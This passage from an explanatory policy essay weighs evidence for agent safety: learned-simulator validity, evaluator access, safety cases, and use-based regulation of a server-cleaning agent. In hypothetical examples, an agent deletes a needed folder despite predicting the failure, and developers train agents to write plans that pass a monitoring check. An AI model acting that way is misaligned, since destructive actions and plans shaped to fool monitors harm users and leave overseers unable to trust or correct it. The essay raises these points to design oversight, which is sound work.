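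If the developer simulated a million emergency stops without a crash, this would establish a very low failure rate inside the model, but the simulated result would be the same if the real grip were 0.2. A second simulator would help only if it did not share the error, and two simulators trained on the same recordings of dry roads might well share it. A few braking tests on a wet track would expose the error at once. Real-world tests are therefore most useful when they check the facts the trained behaviour depends on, such as grip, rather than the general realism of the simulation.

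The company would face the same problem if it trained its agent in a learned simulator of its servers. If the recordings used to build the simulator never included the deletion of a folder that a program needed, the simulator might predict that every program keeps running after any deletion. The agent would learn to delete old folders freely and would pass every test in the simulator. A guardrail that used the same simulator to predict consequences would approve the deletions too.

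### Judging a simulator by its use

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the brief's idea into a checklist, as part of an update to a set of principles for designing, buying and auditing AI systems. Anyone deploying a system that relies on a learned environment would first have to show that the environment is valid for the intended use. This duty would apply once the system's inferences move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certificate, whatever type of world model the system contains.

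The update also adds to the accident record the versions of the model and simulator in use, the safety layer's decisions and when people intervened. It treats the system's picture of its surroundings as a target for attackers, who might tamper with its sensors or training data. A deployer would have to state where the learned environment stops being reliable and who has the power to stop deployment. The principles set no accuracy requirement for simulators, and Stanford Law School considers a rigid regime premature while the science is incomplete.

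The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles already lets manufacturers submit simulated tests as evidence only if they show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces physical tests, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the staff are competent to use it, and whether it suits the conditions the vehicle will drive in. Physical tests remain part of the approval.

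This approach could work for learned simulators, with some difficulty. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can look up the value used for grip on a wet road and correct it. A learned simulator may contain no such number, so the engineer has to infer the grip from simulated stops. Retraining the simulator to fix one error may change its behaviour elsewhere, so a credible assessment would have to apply to a specific version.

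### What an outside evaluator would need

The table shows roughly how much a developer would have to reveal to provide each kind of evidence, and what an outsider could verify with it.

| Evidence | Access needed | Main cost to the developer | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final outcomes** | Ordinary interface and a test environment | Computing time | Whether tasks ended well in the cases tested |
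| **Predictions on request** | The same, plus a copy on which to carry out the action | Computing time and realistic copies | How often predictions are right, including where there is no backup |
| **Action record** | Complete logs of commands and responses | Protecting customers' data and trade secrets | Whether the agent followed rules and made the checks it reported |
| **Unprompted plans and reasoning** | Raw reasoning, not a summary | The risk that competitors use it to train their own models | Whether the agent mentioned a danger, and how much a monitor gains by reading it |
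| **Internal activity** | Weights, or tools for reading activity on the developer's machines | Security and engineers' time | Whether the model represents a fact, and whether altering it changes the action |

An evaluator can test an agent's predictions through the ordinary interface, by comparing its answers with what happens on a copy of the server or by changing a log entry to see whether its decision changes. The evaluator needs access to the agent's raw reasoning to find out what the agent predicts when nobody asks, and to its internal activity to look for facts it doesn't write down.

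Providers can give access to a model's internal activity without handing over its weights. The European Commission accepts access through an online interface, on the provider's premises or on hardware the provider supplies when it monitors models already on sale. The Code also bars providers from training on outside evaluators' test material without permission. Otherwise, a developer could use the evaluator's servers to train the agent, and the next round of tests would measure what the agent had memorized.

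Evaluators need similar access to simulators. Zhang and colleagues describe a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency can't safely stage every rare accident, so it has to rely on simulation, and the most suitable simulator often belongs to the vendor. If the agency can't examine that simulator or use an independently validated one, it depends on the vendor to build the shuttle and decide whether it is safe. The brief suggests that governments use their purchasing power to obtain this access.

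### Plans and predictions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. The Code requires something similar. Providers must justify why a model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

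The company's main claim might be that its agent will cause a billing failure on no more than 1 in 1,000 servers. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous deletion on 5 percent of servers, and a check of its stated plans catches 60 percent of these. Even if the company prevents every deletion the check catches, dangerous deletions will still go ahead on 20 in 1,000 servers. If the company measured the 60 percent on only 50 dangerous cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 46 percent, and dangerous deletions would then go ahead on 27 in 1,000. The plan check reduces the danger but falls far short of supporting the claim.

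The company could instead make the action reversible. If the agent moves old folders to a second disk for 40 days before anyone deletes them, the billing program will fail once, and an engineer can restore its files. This argument depends much less on the agent's foresight. It still fails for a program that runs once a year, so the safety case also needs a claim that the agent or the company can identify such programs. The company could test the agent's predictions on copies of servers that have yearly programs, with the clock moved forward a year.

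Prediction tests would then support the claim about the cases that the other safeguards don't cover. The argument would also need a separate claim that the agent acts on its predictions, supported by tests that change a fact and observe the agent's decision. If the agent correctly predicts that deleting the folder will make a yearly tax program fail, but deletes it anyway, the accurate prediction does nothing for safety.

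Such evidence can undermine a safety case more easily than it can support one. A single confident, false prediction about a common type of program shows that the agent can't be relied on to recognise that danger, while a hundred correct predictions don't show that it will recognise the next one. A safety case could also list results that would suspend it, such as a fall in accuracy after a change of model. The Code similarly requires providers to update their model report when one of the conditions they listed occurs. It also treats a decline in how well people can read a model's written reasoning as information the AI Office may need.

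Formal proofs could also support some claims. The Code lists quantitative safety guarantees among its example safeguards, but proving claims about the agent's permissions would be easier than proving them about every program on the server.

### Require it, encourage it, or regulate by use

One reason to require evidence about an agent's predictions is that even thousands of runs without a failure don't show how the agent would behave on servers unlike the ones tested. Testing its predictions on 50 server copies, chosen because deletion would be dangerous there, could reveal a systematic mistake much sooner. A requirement would also make it harder for developers to leave out bad results, since they can choose what to publish when testing is voluntary.

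However, the methods are new, benchmarks score predictions in different ways, and most research on faithfulness uses small tasks. A regulator that set a minimum score now might choose the wrong one. Developers could also train agents to write plans that pass the check, which would make the evidence less informative. Both Stanford documents oppose a rigid regime for related reasons, and small companies would have the most trouble complying with a detailed one. If the tests were voluntary, evaluators could learn which ones predict real failures before anyone makes them compulsory. But developers would have to share their data on failures, which they have reasons not to do.

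A regulator could also base rules on what an agent is used for and what harm it could do, regardless of how it reasons. Zhang and colleagues want safeguards to follow the setting in which a system is used, because developers can outgrow or evade rules written for a type of model. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's framework, does this with its own support agent. It scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets alone, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. It can diagnose a failed connection between systems but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It never handles security changes. These tiers would still make sense if Dayos replaced the agent with one that reasons in a completely different way.

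The weakness of this approach is that someone has to predict an action's consequences to assign its tier. Deleting a folder to free disk space sounds routine, and it is reversible if there is a backup, but without one the same command can destroy a month's invoices. If the agent assigns the tier, the safeguard depends on the predictions that the rule was meant to avoid examining. The company could put every deletion in the strictest tier, but engineers would then have to approve thousands of harmless ones and might stop reading the requests carefully.

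Regulating AI by use is still the best starting point, because it limits the extra evidence to uses that justify it. Where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, a regulator could reasonably require independent tests of the agent's predictions in realistic copies of its working environment, since these tests need little access beyond the ordinary interface. It could also require that any learned simulator used as evidence be compared with reality. Faithfulness scores and readings of internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be conditions of approval, though evaluators should have the access they need to improve them.

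The accident record that the Stanford brief proposes could also include the agent's forecasts, with little extra work. Before an irreversible action, the agent would write down what it expects to change, how likely it thinks serious damage is, and when someone could check. For old_exports, it might write that no program will fail by the end of next month, with a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The forecast would not explain the deletion, because the agent may not have used it to decide. But after a few hundred forecasts, the company could tell whether the failures that the agent rates at 2 percent happen 2 percent of the time or 20 percent.
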